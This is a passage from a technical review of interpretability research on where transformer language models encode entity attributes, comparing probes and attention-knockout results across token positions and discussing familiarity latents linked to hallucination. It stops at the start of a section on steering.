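Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether a linear probe can recover a continuous attribute. They ran names through Llama-2 and Pythia models and saved the hidden state at each name's last token. The names covered about 40,000 places around the world, 20,000 places in New York City and 38,000 historical figures. The probes predicted latitude and longitude for places and year of death for people.

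Such predictions are usually scored with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On names absent from the training set, accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. At 60% of the model's depth, R² for places on the world map was 0.88 in Llama-2-7b and 0.91 in the 70b model. For years of death it was 0.79 and 0.84, and for New York places, which are mostly obscure, it was only 0.22 and 0.36. A small nonlinear network did hardly any better, so the linear probes probably missed little.

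A probe can score well even if the model records only which country each place is in, because the probe can learn where each country lies and put every place at its centre. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving countries out of the training data. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions fell closer to a place's true location than its own predicted position did, so lower is better and guessing gives 0.5. In the 70b model, leaving countries out raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. For historical figures, leaving out a century barely changed the error.

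Part of these scores may come from single pieces of a name, such as "Islands" in "Canary Islands", but the improvement over the early layers suggests that the probes use more than that.

### Relations as linear maps

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, covered a wider range of attributes: 47 relations, such as the instrument a musician plays or the colour of a fruit. For each relation, they approximated everything the model does between the name and its answer by one linear map:

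o ≈ βWs + b

Here, s is the hidden state at the name's last token and o is the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the answer. W describes how small changes in s change o, b is a constant vector, and β is a scaling factor. The researchers calculated W and b from the model itself, averaging over eight examples, so they didn't have to train a probe that might learn the task on its own.

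In almost half of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the full GPT-J model for over 60% of new subjects. It did much worse on the starting vectors, which supports the claim that enrichment has to come first. For the sport an athlete plays, the map worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word takes over at that point. When they rewrote the prompts so that the sport came directly after the name, the late decline disappeared.

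Some knowledge didn't fit this form. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method tested reproduced more than 6% of these answers from the last token of the company's name. The model may need several layers to pick one name out of so many, or it may assemble the answer elsewhere.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a more recent study with more data, also read the last token of the name, using trained probes to predict the answer's output vector. It measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the right answer comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. The averages at the best layer were 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies, 0.56 for buildings and 0.44 for films. These results confirm that much of the information a model stores about an entity is linearly readable at the last token, and that the amount depends heavily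 on the kind of entity.

Each of these studies held out different material, so their scores support different conclusions.

| Study | Position | Layers | Held out for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Last token of the name | All; level from about half depth | Names; also whole countries, centuries or types of entity |
| Hernandez and colleagues | Last token of the name | Chosen for each relation; 7–17 for sport | All subjects except eight, redrawn 24 times |
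| *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* | Last token of the name | Best layer | 20% of subjects |

The last two studies also dropped any fact the model hadn't learned. Their scores therefore measure how well a probe reads learned facts, and would probably be lower on an unfiltered list of names. Names in the training and test sets may also share pieces, even when no full name appears in both. If the training set has several places ending in "County" and most are in the United States, a probe can do well on new counties just by linking "County" to the United States.

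### Separating one attribute from another

Paris is in France, which is in Europe, and its people speak French. A probe for continent may succeed because it has learned to detect the country, which determines the continent.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAVEL*, a benchmark for methods that tell such attributes apart. It covers 3,552 cities and 928 Nobel laureates, as well as verbs, physical objects and occupations. A method has to find a feature, meaning a part of the model's internal vectors, that carries one attribute and no others. The benchmark lets the method choose the token position and layer, so a researcher who wants to test the last token has to restrict the search to that position.

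The test uses activation patching. Given "Paris is in the continent of", the researchers replace the feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. If the model now answers "Asia", the feature carries the continent. They then make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French", and if it becomes "Japanese", the feature carries the language too. The score is the average of two success rates:

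score = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Cause is how often the intended attribute changes, and Iso is how often the other attributes stay the same. Copying the complete state of Tokyo would ideally give a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 0, for an average score of 0.5. A feature that does nothing also gets 0.5, so a score near 0.5 means the method has not separated the attributes.

RAVEL splits its data into training, development and test sets (50/25/25) in two ways. One split holds out entities and keeps the prompts the same, while the other holds out prompt templates and keeps the entities the same. A feature that only captures a memorized list of cities could pass the second test, so only the first shows whether the feature works for new cities.

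In Llama2-7B, the best method was one that Huang and colleagues trained both to change the chosen attribute and to leave the others alone. An ordinary probe is trained only to predict an attribute, so it can rely on a related one. High probe accuracy at the last token shows that the attribute is recoverable there, but not that the model stores it separately.

### The last token or the average

After Meng and Geva made the case for the last token, the other studies so far assumed it was the right choice. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested it against an alternative. They inserted the vector for a name at the bottom of the same model, along with a trained vector that prompts the model to write out the name. An attempt counted as a success only if every token was correct.

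Using only the last token, the best models reproduced up to 65% of the names in a standard collection of news text. The middle layers worked best, and a name's frequency in training data mattered more than its number of tokens. When the researchers trained the same method on random three-token sequences, Microsoft's Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of them. This confirms that models treat names as units and don't keep a copy of the preceding tokens.

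Morand and colleagues conclude that the last token does not, in general, hold the complete name. That conclusion is well supported, but it doesn't challenge the idea that the last token holds the entity's full meaning, as they take it to. A vector can contain many facts about Benoit Mandelbrot without containing the tokens "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t", and token erasure gives a reason to expect this. The scoring was also strict, since it counted "New York City" as a failure when the text had "NYC".

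Their comparison supports this distinction. Averaging the vectors of all the name's tokens made the name easier to reproduce. But when they trained a linear map from landmarks to countries on 50 examples, the last token gave better results than the average, with 74% of the countries exactly right. The last token is therefore still a good choice for probing what an entity is like, though the average is better for probing how its name is written.

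### Names that share a last token

"Michael Jordan" and a little-known "Keith Jordan" end in the same token, and a probe at that token should find basketball only for the first. A simple sum of the two names' vectors could not support this. The score of a linear probe on a sum is itself a sum, so

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

If the probe gives both basketball players high scores, it has to give the two invented names equally high scores on average. A nonlinear step is needed to make the averages differ.

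Nanda and colleagues found that the feed-forward layers combine the tokens of a name. After these layers, the vector for "Michael Jordan" has a substantial component that one can't predict from the vectors for names such as "Michael Smith" and "John Jordan". The effect was clearly larger than in layers with random weights. This is good evidence that the model represents the full name, though some of a probe's score could still come from the surname.

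To check whether a probe responds to the whole name or only to its parts, a researcher can test it on names with swapped parts. If "Michael Duncan" scores as high as "Tim Duncan", the probe is responding only to the parts. It also helps to keep all names with the same last token on one side of the train-test split.

### Names recognizable from an early token

The answer doesn't always come from the last token. In individual traces published by Meng and colleagues, the model's answer for the maker of "Windows Media Player" depended on "Windows", and the last word had little effect. Its answer for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric" depended on "Mitsubishi", and restoring the state at "Electric" made the right answer slightly less likely. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was "Madame", presumably because the title suggests France.

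These cases have different explanations. "Mitsubishi" identifies a group of companies, most of them headquartered in the same city, so the model can retrieve the answer early. "Madame" doesn't identify anyone, so it only supports a guess. The trace doesn't show that the last token lacks the information in either case. Later positions may read it from the earlier token, and a probe at "Electric" might still find Tokyo. By contrast, the model needed the final letter of "NTFS", a file system from Microsoft.

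An early token can be enough to identify some attributes of an entity but not others. In a program's name, for example, "Windows" indicates the manufacturer but not what the program does. The last token is therefore the safer choice for a probe that has to cover many names and attributes.

### Ambiguous names and context

Michael Jordan is also the name of a prominent statistician. Even if a text has introduced the statistician, the early lookup may incorrectly put basketball at "Jordan", where a probe could find it. Nanda and colleagues found that, for the athletes in their study, the lookup in layers 2 to 6 depended on the name and not on the text before it.

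Context has more influence in later layers. A separate test on ordinary text compared hidden states computed from the full text with those computed from at most the nine preceding tokens. The two were very similar in the first layers and became less similar over roughly the first ten. A model could therefore retrieve the best-known entity with a given name first, then use context to correct this in the middle layers. That would be a reason to probe ambiguous names at later layers than other names, but the athlete study doesn't test this because it used names without competing contexts.

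Other results show that context matters somewhat, but not how well it resolves ambiguity. Gurnee and Tegmark tried adding hints that a place was in the United States or New York, partly because names like "City Hall" are ambiguous, and accuracy hardly changed. But they averaged accuracy over all names, most of which are probably not ambiguous. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy noticeably, so the state at the last token does depend on what precedes it.

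False statements seem to affect the vector less than they affect the answer. Hernandez and colleagues told GPT-J twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then had it complete the sentence a third time. Across 11,891 such prompts, the model's top answer was correct only 2% of the time. Their linear map, applied to the vector at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases. But "England" meant the same country throughout these prompts, and only the claims about it changed. To test whether context changes which entity a name refers to, one could put the same name after a sentence about each entity that shares it and compare the probe's results.

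Because of causal attention, a clarification that comes after the name, as in "Michael Jordan, the statistician", can't help a probe at "Jordan".

### Descriptions instead of names

A description such as "the City of Lights" refers to a place without naming it. When Morand and colleagues applied their decoding method to this phrase in Phi-2, the method returned "City of Lights" at layer 6, "Paris, the City of Light" at layer 11 and plain "Paris" at layers 26 and 32, all from the token "Lights". The model had connected the description with Paris at the phrase's last token.

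This is a single example, and the phrase is a well-known nickname that often appears beside "Paris" in training text. A model can memorize it as it would a name. A description like "the city where Marie Curie died" is harder because the model has to retrieve a fact about one entity before it can identify another. Nanda and colleagues expect that multi-step recall may not follow the pattern they found for athletes. A probe at the last token of such a description could fail even when the model eventually gives the right answer.

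## Reading entity attributes at later tokens

When a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", it makes the prediction at "by", three tokens after the name ends. Whether the information about the owner comes from the name's last token or from somewhere else, it is present at "by", so a researcher could probe that position instead.

### Blocking the route from the name

Geva and colleagues traced this movement with attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to another in chosen layers. In each head, position r normally gives position c the weight

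A(r, c) = exp(s(r, c) + M(r, c)) / Σ exp(s(r, k) + M(r, k))

Here s is the attention score, the sum runs over every position k, and the mask M is 0 for every position that r can attend to. Setting M(r, c) to −∞ makes only r's attention weight on c zero. Causal tracing finds states that can restore an answer, whereas knockout tests whether the answer depends on information passing directly between two positions.

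"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" (Geva et al., 2023) blocked the prompt's last token from attending to the entity's name. It did this in a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and moved the window through the model. Blocking the name in the middle to upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the question, cut it by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. So the last token seems to take in the question first and the information about the entity afterwards.

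The 60% drop is partly due to a quirk of GPT models. Blocking attention to the first token of a text harms the prediction whatever that token is, and many of these prompts begin with the name. When the first token was left visible, blocking the name cut the probability by up to 40%, and the two peaks remained.

To find out which part of the name matters, they hid all of its tokens except one. In GPT-2 XL, the model usually still predicted the answer when the visible token was the name's last. When only an earlier token was visible, the answer's probability typically fell by 50–100%. This is better evidence for the last token than a successful probe, because it shows that the model uses that position.

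Knockout blocks only the direct route, and only in the chosen layers. Information from "Music" may already have moved to "owned", and from there it can reach "by". Blocking several layers at once reduces this leakage but doesn't remove it, so a small effect is weak evidence that the information came from somewhere other than the name.

### What attention copies

Attribute extraction is the copying of an attribute from the entity's last token to a later position. To detect it, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the attention output at the end of the prompt and checked whether the best match was the answer the model went on to give. The two matched in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J, compared with 31.3% and 41% for feed-forward outputs.

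| Positions the prompt's end can attend to | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| All except the entity's last token | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| All except the whole name | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Only itself and the entity's last token | 44.4% | 34.8% |

Hiding only the entity's last token nearly halves the extraction rate in both models. But in GPT-J, when only that token and the end of the prompt are visible, the model makes fewer than half of its usual extractions. Hiding the first token and losing the question may each explain some of the shortfall.

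Extraction also changes which attribute stands out. The eventual answer had an average rank of about 1,000 among some 50,000 vocabulary entries in the vector at the entity's last token, but it ranked first in the attention output. The heads had therefore extracted one attribute from many, and a logit lens applied at the entity's last token would usually not have revealed it.

The attention heads themselves may store some of the knowledge. Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights link one of the name's tokens to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple", in 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. Enrichment still matters, because extraction fell by up to half when they gave the attention layers the name's early-layer states.

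This makes it difficult to probe for attributes at the name. If the state at "Classic" identifies the product and a head's weights convert that identity into "Apple", a linear probe with the same weights would succeed. But a probe trained on other products cannot learn those weights, so it could fail on a new name even though the model answers correctly. After extraction, the manufacturer is in the vector at the end of the prompt, where a probe should learn to read it more easily.

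The layers and components may also differ in newer models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention at the entity's last token contributes more to recall than the feed-forward layers do, while in the GPT models the feed-forward layers contribute more.

### Attributes that nobody asked for

Extraction is only partly selective. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) sorts the attention heads active on prompts such as "plays the sport of" into three types. Subject heads attend to the name and copy the entity's attributes, relation heads attend to the question and promote answers of the right kind, and mixed heads do both. Subject heads respond to almost any factual prompt, so they also copy attributes irrelevant to the question.

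*InversionView* (2024) examined 25 heads and found something similar. One head moves a person's profession, and another moves their language or nationality. In the paper's example, "LGA 775 is created by", heads that read the name promote "chip", "hardware" and "Intel", while heads that read the question promote "Apple", "Nintendo" and "Intel", so the two sets of contributions add up only for "Intel".

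A probe at the end of a prompt about a person's birthplace might therefore still find their profession. But relation heads can contribute much the same vector for every entity. If the prompt asks for a sport, that vector will point towards sports in general, which doesn't help a probe tell a footballer from a golfer.

### The token just after the name

The token after the name has access to everything in the name, but its low attributes rate suggests that it's a poor place to read stored facts. Geva and colleagues measured that rate with the logit lens, and a trained probe might find more attributes there.

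He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, studied what later tokens contribute when Qwen3-8B has to repeat a name from its prompt. In a typical prompt, they state that a friend is Einstein and then ask for the friend's name. They changed the knockout method because masking the name with −∞ makes the remaining attention weights grow until they sum to one again. If the name had a weight of 0.4 and a comma 0.1, masking the name would raise the comma's weight to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. They instead set the name's weight to zero after normalization, which leaves the comma at 0.1.

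They stopped all the words between the name and the end of the prompt from attending to the name, but still let the end attend to it. Almost half the time, the model then gave a different form of the right name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompt formats it often failed altogether, answering "Mouse" for "Nobel" in one case. The end of the prompt now attended much less to the name in late layers, and restoring that attention repaired nearly all the failures.

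A later token can affect the answer by changing where the model attends, without containing the answer. He and colleagues found that these tokens generally held no usable information about the entity, except for words that were both true of it and closely associated with it, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein". Copying a name is a different task from recalling a fact, but the result suggests that a token need not have held the attribute just because knocking it out harms the answer.

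### Commas and full stops

Punctuation after a name can hold more information than an ordinary word there. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that models collect a phrase's sentiment at the comma or full stop that closes it, and sometimes at a noun, then read it from these tokens, which are called summary positions.

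Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8b a story in which John hates parties, Mark loves them and both are invited to a gala, then tested its prediction of how John felt. They replaced the value vectors, which attention copies, with those from a story in which John loves parties and Mark hates them. They kept the attention weights fixed so that the model couldn't attend elsewhere. Replacing the vectors for the whole phrase, including its comma, reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 75%. Leaving out the comma lowered the reduction to 38%, and replacing only the vectors at the commas gave a reduction of 37%.

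The summaries mattered more when more text followed them. The researchers added irrelevant text after each preference and measured the ratio of the effect of replacing the full stop to the effect of replacing the words before it. This ratio rose from 0.29 with no added text to 1.15 with 22 added tokens.

The effect also held on real film reviews that the model had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only from commas lowered accuracy to 82%, so the commas account for nearly half of the loss. They account for only about a quarter of the drop in the model's preference for the right label, which fell by 71% when the direction was removed from every token and by 18% when it was removed only from commas.

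These results concern an opinion that the text expresses, but Neil Young's profession is usually not in the text, and there is no obvious reason for the model to copy it to a comma. It remains an open question whether commas collect stored facts about the entities before them.

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, study something closer to entity attributes. They wrote 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters, using four sentences per character to imply one of 15 traits, such as patience or honesty. They trained probes on activations at the full stops, taken from layer 45 of the 64 in Qwen3-32B. The current character's trait could be read almost perfectly, and the previous character's trait could be read to a large extent. The traits of earlier characters were harder to read, except for the first character's.

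The probe weights for the current character and the previous one were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. To answer questions such as who in the story is tall, the model relied on the representation at the character's own tokens, although the same information could also be read at the next character's full stops. A probe at a full stop can therefore return the wrong person's trait, or one that the model doesn't use from that position.

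*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that information about an object's state was roughly confined to mentions of that object. For example, it tested whether a probe on the mention of a key could detect that a chest was open. The extent of this confinement varied with the model and the data.

### The end of a question

At the end of a prompt, the question largely determines which entity's information is readable. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models a text that puts objects into seven boxes, moves some of them and ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained probes on the final "the". In CodeLlama-13B, probes for whether an object was in the box named in that phrase reached nearly 90% accuracy (chance is about 50%). Probes for which box each object was in stayed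 below 30% (chance is about 12%).

The boxes are separate entities, while the irrelevant attributes that subject heads copy all belong to one entity. Perhaps a question selects strongly among entities but only weakly among the selected entity's attributes. This is a guess, because the evidence comes from different models and tasks. Recall also varies with depth. *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs* (Lei and Cooper, 2025) reports that middle layers support the recall of related attributes that the prompt didn't request, and that later layers narrow this down.

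A probe near the end of a prompt may also be detecting the next few words the model will write. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict what GPT-J would write after the next token from a single hidden state. A trained prompt predicted the model's output correctly more than 48% of the time, against 20.1% for a baseline that used only pairs of adjacent words. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, one state may already determine both "New" and "York". A probe for cities that succeeds at "in" could be detecting these upcoming words, in which case it would fail in a sentence about the building's architect.

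### Questions with an intermediate entity

Some questions require the model to identify an entity that the prompt never names. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model has to identify John Lennon as the performer and then Yoko Ono as his spouse. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied where in the model Lennon and Ono each appear. They call Lennon the bridge entity.

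They built 82,020 such questions and removed those that a model could answer from a shortened version, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". They used Patchscopes with a second prompt that elicits an entity's name and a short description. The table covers questions the models answered correctly. Each cell shows how often Patchscopes found the entity and the average layer where it first did.

| Model | Layers | Lennon at "Imagine" | Lennon at "is" | Ono at "is" |
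|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

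In every model, Lennon appears at the last token of "Imagine" well before Ono appears at the end of the prompt. In knockout and two other tests, relevant information passed between these positions in 78–97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers. Biran and colleagues conclude that the model identifies the bridge entity, Lennon, at "Imagine", moves the result to the end of the prompt and finds his spouse there.

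The order at "is" fits the proposed sequence less well. In three of the six models, Ono appears there at an earlier average layer than Lennon. The averages cover different questions, so they don't rule out that sequence, but a model may not need to form a readable representation of Lennon at "is".

The figures for "Imagine" could also be too high. When prompted for a description, the second run of the model might use its own layers to get from a vector for the song to the singer. The method also counted a success if any of three samples at any insertion layer was right. The figures could instead be too low, because the method can miss information that is present, as it did for Ono in 14–29% of the correct answers.

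When a model answered both single-fact questions correctly but failed the combined question, it generally resolved the bridge entity in a later layer than when it succeeded. Biran and colleagues reran the failed questions, copying a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one so that more layers could process it. For 32–66% of these questions, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. This is an upper limit, because a question counted if any layer pair worked, and a 40-layer model has hundreds of pairs.

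For a probe, the wording of these prompts matters as much as the choice of layers. In "The performer of Imagine", the question comes before the name, so the model has already processed it when it reaches the name. A test of whether the name's last token holds an attribute that the prompt hasn't yet asked for should put the question after the name, as in "Imagine was performed by".

### How the positions compare

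At the entity's last token, the best layer to probe may come after the first layer where an attribute becomes readable. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* found that linear readability peaked about three quarters of the way through all three of its models. An athlete's sport, by contrast, was already readable a fifth of the way through Pythia.

| Position | Attributes present | Depth | Effect of a question after the name | Other context mixed in |
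|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity's last token | Many stored facts | From about a fifth; peak near three quarters | None | Words before the name |
| Token just after | Fewer, by the logit lens | Unclear | Slight, since little or none of the question has appeared | The same, plus the token itself |
| Comma or full stop | Sentiment and traits expressed in the text; stored facts largely untested | Middle layers, for traits | Depends on whether the question comes first | The clause and previous entities |
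| End of a question | The requested attribute and some others | Middle to upper layers | Strong | The whole prompt |

The table combines studies with different models, attributes and methods, so researchers can't use it to tell how much accuracy they would gain or lose by moving a particular probe.

A few studies have used the same measure at several token positions. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained the same kind of probe at the entity's last token and at the first generated token. The probes predicted the source of the model's knowledge, not an attribute of the entity. The layers that contributed most were 14 and 16 in Llama-3.1-8B, 14 and 19 in Mistral-7B, and 18 and 21 in Qwen2.5-7B. Studies of hallucination have made similar comparisons using their own labels.

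Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people and probed for the same facts, such as birth city and employer, at six points in the text. When each person had one biography with its sentences in a fixed order, the facts were spread over the words of the biography, and the models couldn't answer questions about people left out of the question-answering training. With several wordings or shuffled sentence orders, the facts were almost entirely readable at the name.

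The likely reason is that in a single fixed biography, the model can predict the employer from the unusual combination of details before it. When the order of the details changes, the name is the most reliable clue. A large model's training data probably describes famous people in many wordings and obscure people in few, so the best position for a probe could depend on how famous the person is.

No published study appears to have fully compared token positions in an ordinary pretrained model by training a separate probe at each position on the same names and attribute labels.

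### A matched comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to compare positions for reading a person's profession. Every prompt could begin with the same sentence and end in the same word:

- At noon Neil Young arrived. The arriving person's profession is
- At noon Neil Young arrived. The arriving person's birthplace is
- At noon Neil Young arrived. The current weather is

The opening words keep the name out of the first position, which has its own effect on GPT models. The probes read "Young", "arrived", the full stop and the final "is". All three prompts end in "is", so the last word itself can't cause a difference between them. The question doesn't repeat the name, because that would put a second copy of the name's last token near the end.

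Because attention is causal, the state at "Young" must be the same in all three prompts, apart from rounding. If it isn't, the program is reading the wrong position.

All positions need the same people, labels and split. All of a person's prompts go in the same set (training, validation or test), and people whose names end in the same token are kept together. Each position gets its own probe, because *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that a direction fitted at the last token of a text didn't transfer to scoring every token. Moving one probe along the sentence would therefore put positions it wasn't fitted at at a disadvantage. The best layer for each position is chosen on the validation names, and the test names are used only for the final score.

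Earlier studies often kept only facts the model could state correctly. Doing so here would favour the final "is" when the prompt calls for a profession, because the model is about to write the answer there. The researcher should report results for all people as well as for those whose facts the model states correctly.

Since the same people appear at both positions, the comparison can be paired. If b test names are right only at "is" and c only at "Young", out of n, then

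difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With 300 names, b = 24 and c = 9, the difference is 5 percentage points and the standard error is about 1.9. That would be reasonable evidence for a small advantage at "is", which a reader might have missed if given only two separate accuracy figures.

To test where the attribute comes from, the researcher blocks "is" from attending to the name in every layer, and then blocks every later token from attending to the name. As a control, they block attention to the same number of unrelated tokens. Blocking attention can change how a vector encodes the attribute without removing it, so it's worth training a new probe on the blocked runs too. Running the test with and without rescaling the remaining attention weights would show whether the result depends on rescaling.

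### What the results would show

The percentages below are invented for illustration. They assume four equally common professions, so guessing gives 25%. In the last column, "is" can't attend to the name in any layer, but the words between them can.

| Pattern | "Young" | "is", weather | "is", birthplace | "is", profession | "is", profession, name blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied on request | 82% | 34% | 41% | 84% | 30% |
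| Carried forward | 82% | 76% | 78% | 83% | 29% |
| Relayed by other words | 82% | 34% | 42% | 84% | 79% |
| Readable only at the end | 46% | 31% | 35% | 81% | 28% |
| Not extracted | 82% | 33% | 36% | 45% | 29% |

If the model copies the profession on request, the profession can be read at both positions when the prompt asks for it, but only at "Young" in general text. We would expect this result based on the GPT-2 XL and GPT-J experiments. The slightly higher score for the birthplace question than for the weather would fit subject heads copying some unrequested attributes.

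If the model carries the profession forward, the representation at the final "is" contains it even in a sentence about the weather. The choice of token position then matters little for texts about one person but could matter a great deal for texts about several.

If blocking the direct route hardly lowers the score, information about the profession has probably passed through the words in between. Stopping every later token from attending to the name should reduce accuracy to about 25%. Stopping "is" from attending to "arrived", the full stop and "profession", one at a time, would show which of them relays the information. If accuracy stays high even when every later token is blocked from the name, the label must be leaking from somewhere else, such as an opening sentence that differs between musicians and politicians.

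There are at least two possible explanations when a profession is readable only at the end. The model may retrieve it there, as Biran and colleagues suggest for the second step of their questions. Or the state at "Young" may identify the person in a form that attention heads can convert into a profession, but the probe had too few examples to learn that conversion. Applying the heads' own weights to the state at "Young" would help distinguish the two. If that yields the profession, a linear map from that state to the profession exists and the probe failed to find it.

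In the last row, the model represents the fact at the name but doesn't carry it to the end. It would presumably answer many of these questions wrongly, which is easy to check. A researcher who probed only the end would wrongly conclude that the model hasn't stored the professions, when it has failed to retrieve them.

Researchers can test how much other context gets mixed in by adding a second person to the prompt, as in "At noon Neil Young arrived and Marie Curie left." They pick pairs with different professions and ask about the arriving person in half the prompts and the departing person in the other half. Suppose accuracy at "is" falls from 84% to 70%. With four professions, if the errors were unrelated to the other person, a third of them would match that person's profession, which is 10% of all prompts. If the probe predicts the other person's profession in 20% of prompts, the vector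 probably mixes information about the two people.

"Curie" can't affect the state at "Young" in that sentence because it comes later. Half of the prompts should mention Curie first, so that the test at the name's last token is equally hard.

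## Familiarity signals at the entity's last token and hallucination

A probe can find a person's profession at the last token of their name only if the model has learned the profession. If it hasn't, the model may still hallucinate, giving a fluent but false answer. Several teams have therefore searched the same position for a familiarity signal, meaning a direction or probe score that separates entities the model can recall facts about from those it can't.

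Three things often go together but are distinct: whether a name appeared in the model's training data, whether the model can recall facts about the entity, and whether it answers a particular question correctly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The model could evidently recall that Karpathy works on deep learning, but it named a famous deep learning paper that he did not write. A model can also answer correctly about a person it has no information on, for example by guessing that someone with an Italian name was born in Italy. And a name might appear thousands of times in author lists without giving the model many facts to recall.

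### Sparse autoencoder latents

Much of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. A single number in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set:

x ≈ Σ a_j d_j + b

Each d_j is a fixed direction, b is a constant vector, and a_j, called a latent, is the amount of direction j in this state. The autoencoder computes each latent by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in x and setting the result to zero unless it passes a learned threshold. Training penalizes the error in rebuilding x and the number of latents active at once. Since only a few can be active, each tends to respond to one recognizable kind of text.

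Unlike a probe, an autoencoder learns without labels. Researchers use labels afterwards to look for latents that match the property they want to study.

### Latents for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 2 models and later repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the models complete statements about each one's attributes. They labeled an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got none right, and they discarded the rest.

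These labels are imprecise because a model can guess attributes correctly. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing each attribute of an unfamiliar entity, independently of the others. It would then get at least two of a song's four attributes right 18% of the time, and at least two of a film's six attributes right 34% of the time. In practice, a genre is much easier to guess than a director. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge the problem and aimed only for a reasonable division.

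They then read the latents at each entity's last token. A latent's separation score for known entities is

s = f_known − f_unknown

where each f is the share of entities in that group for which the latent is active. If a latent is active for 180 of 200 known players and 12 of 150 unknown ones, its score is 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82. For latents that detect unknown entities, the subtraction goes the other way.

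A latent with a high score for players might only detect famous athletes. To find a general latent, the researchers compared each latent's lowest score across the four entity types and chose the latent with the highest one. With the invented scores below, they would choose A, although B scores higher for players.

| Latent | Players | Films | Songs | Cities | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
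| B | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of tokens in random text, since those would not be specific to entities.

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The lowest score across entity types followed a similar pattern, so the middle layers had both the most accurate and the most general latents. The other two models also had their best latents in the middle layers. Other studies found enrichment well under way at roughly this depth, as one would expect if the signal depends on what the model has retrieved.

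The chosen latents respond to whole names. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity latent is active on "Yellow Submarine" and the unknown-entity latent on "Turquoise Submarine", although both titles end in the same word.

A further test used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity latent was active for 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The known-entity latent was active for 6%, 22% and 13%. The unknown-entity latent was thus active more often in every model, as expected, but in the Gemma models it missed almost half of the songs. Some titles may also belong to older songs or consist of phrases common in the training data. A single latent is therefore a general but rather crude detector of unfamiliar entities.

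### Steering a model towards refusal

To find out whether these directions affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the hidden state:

x_new = x + αd

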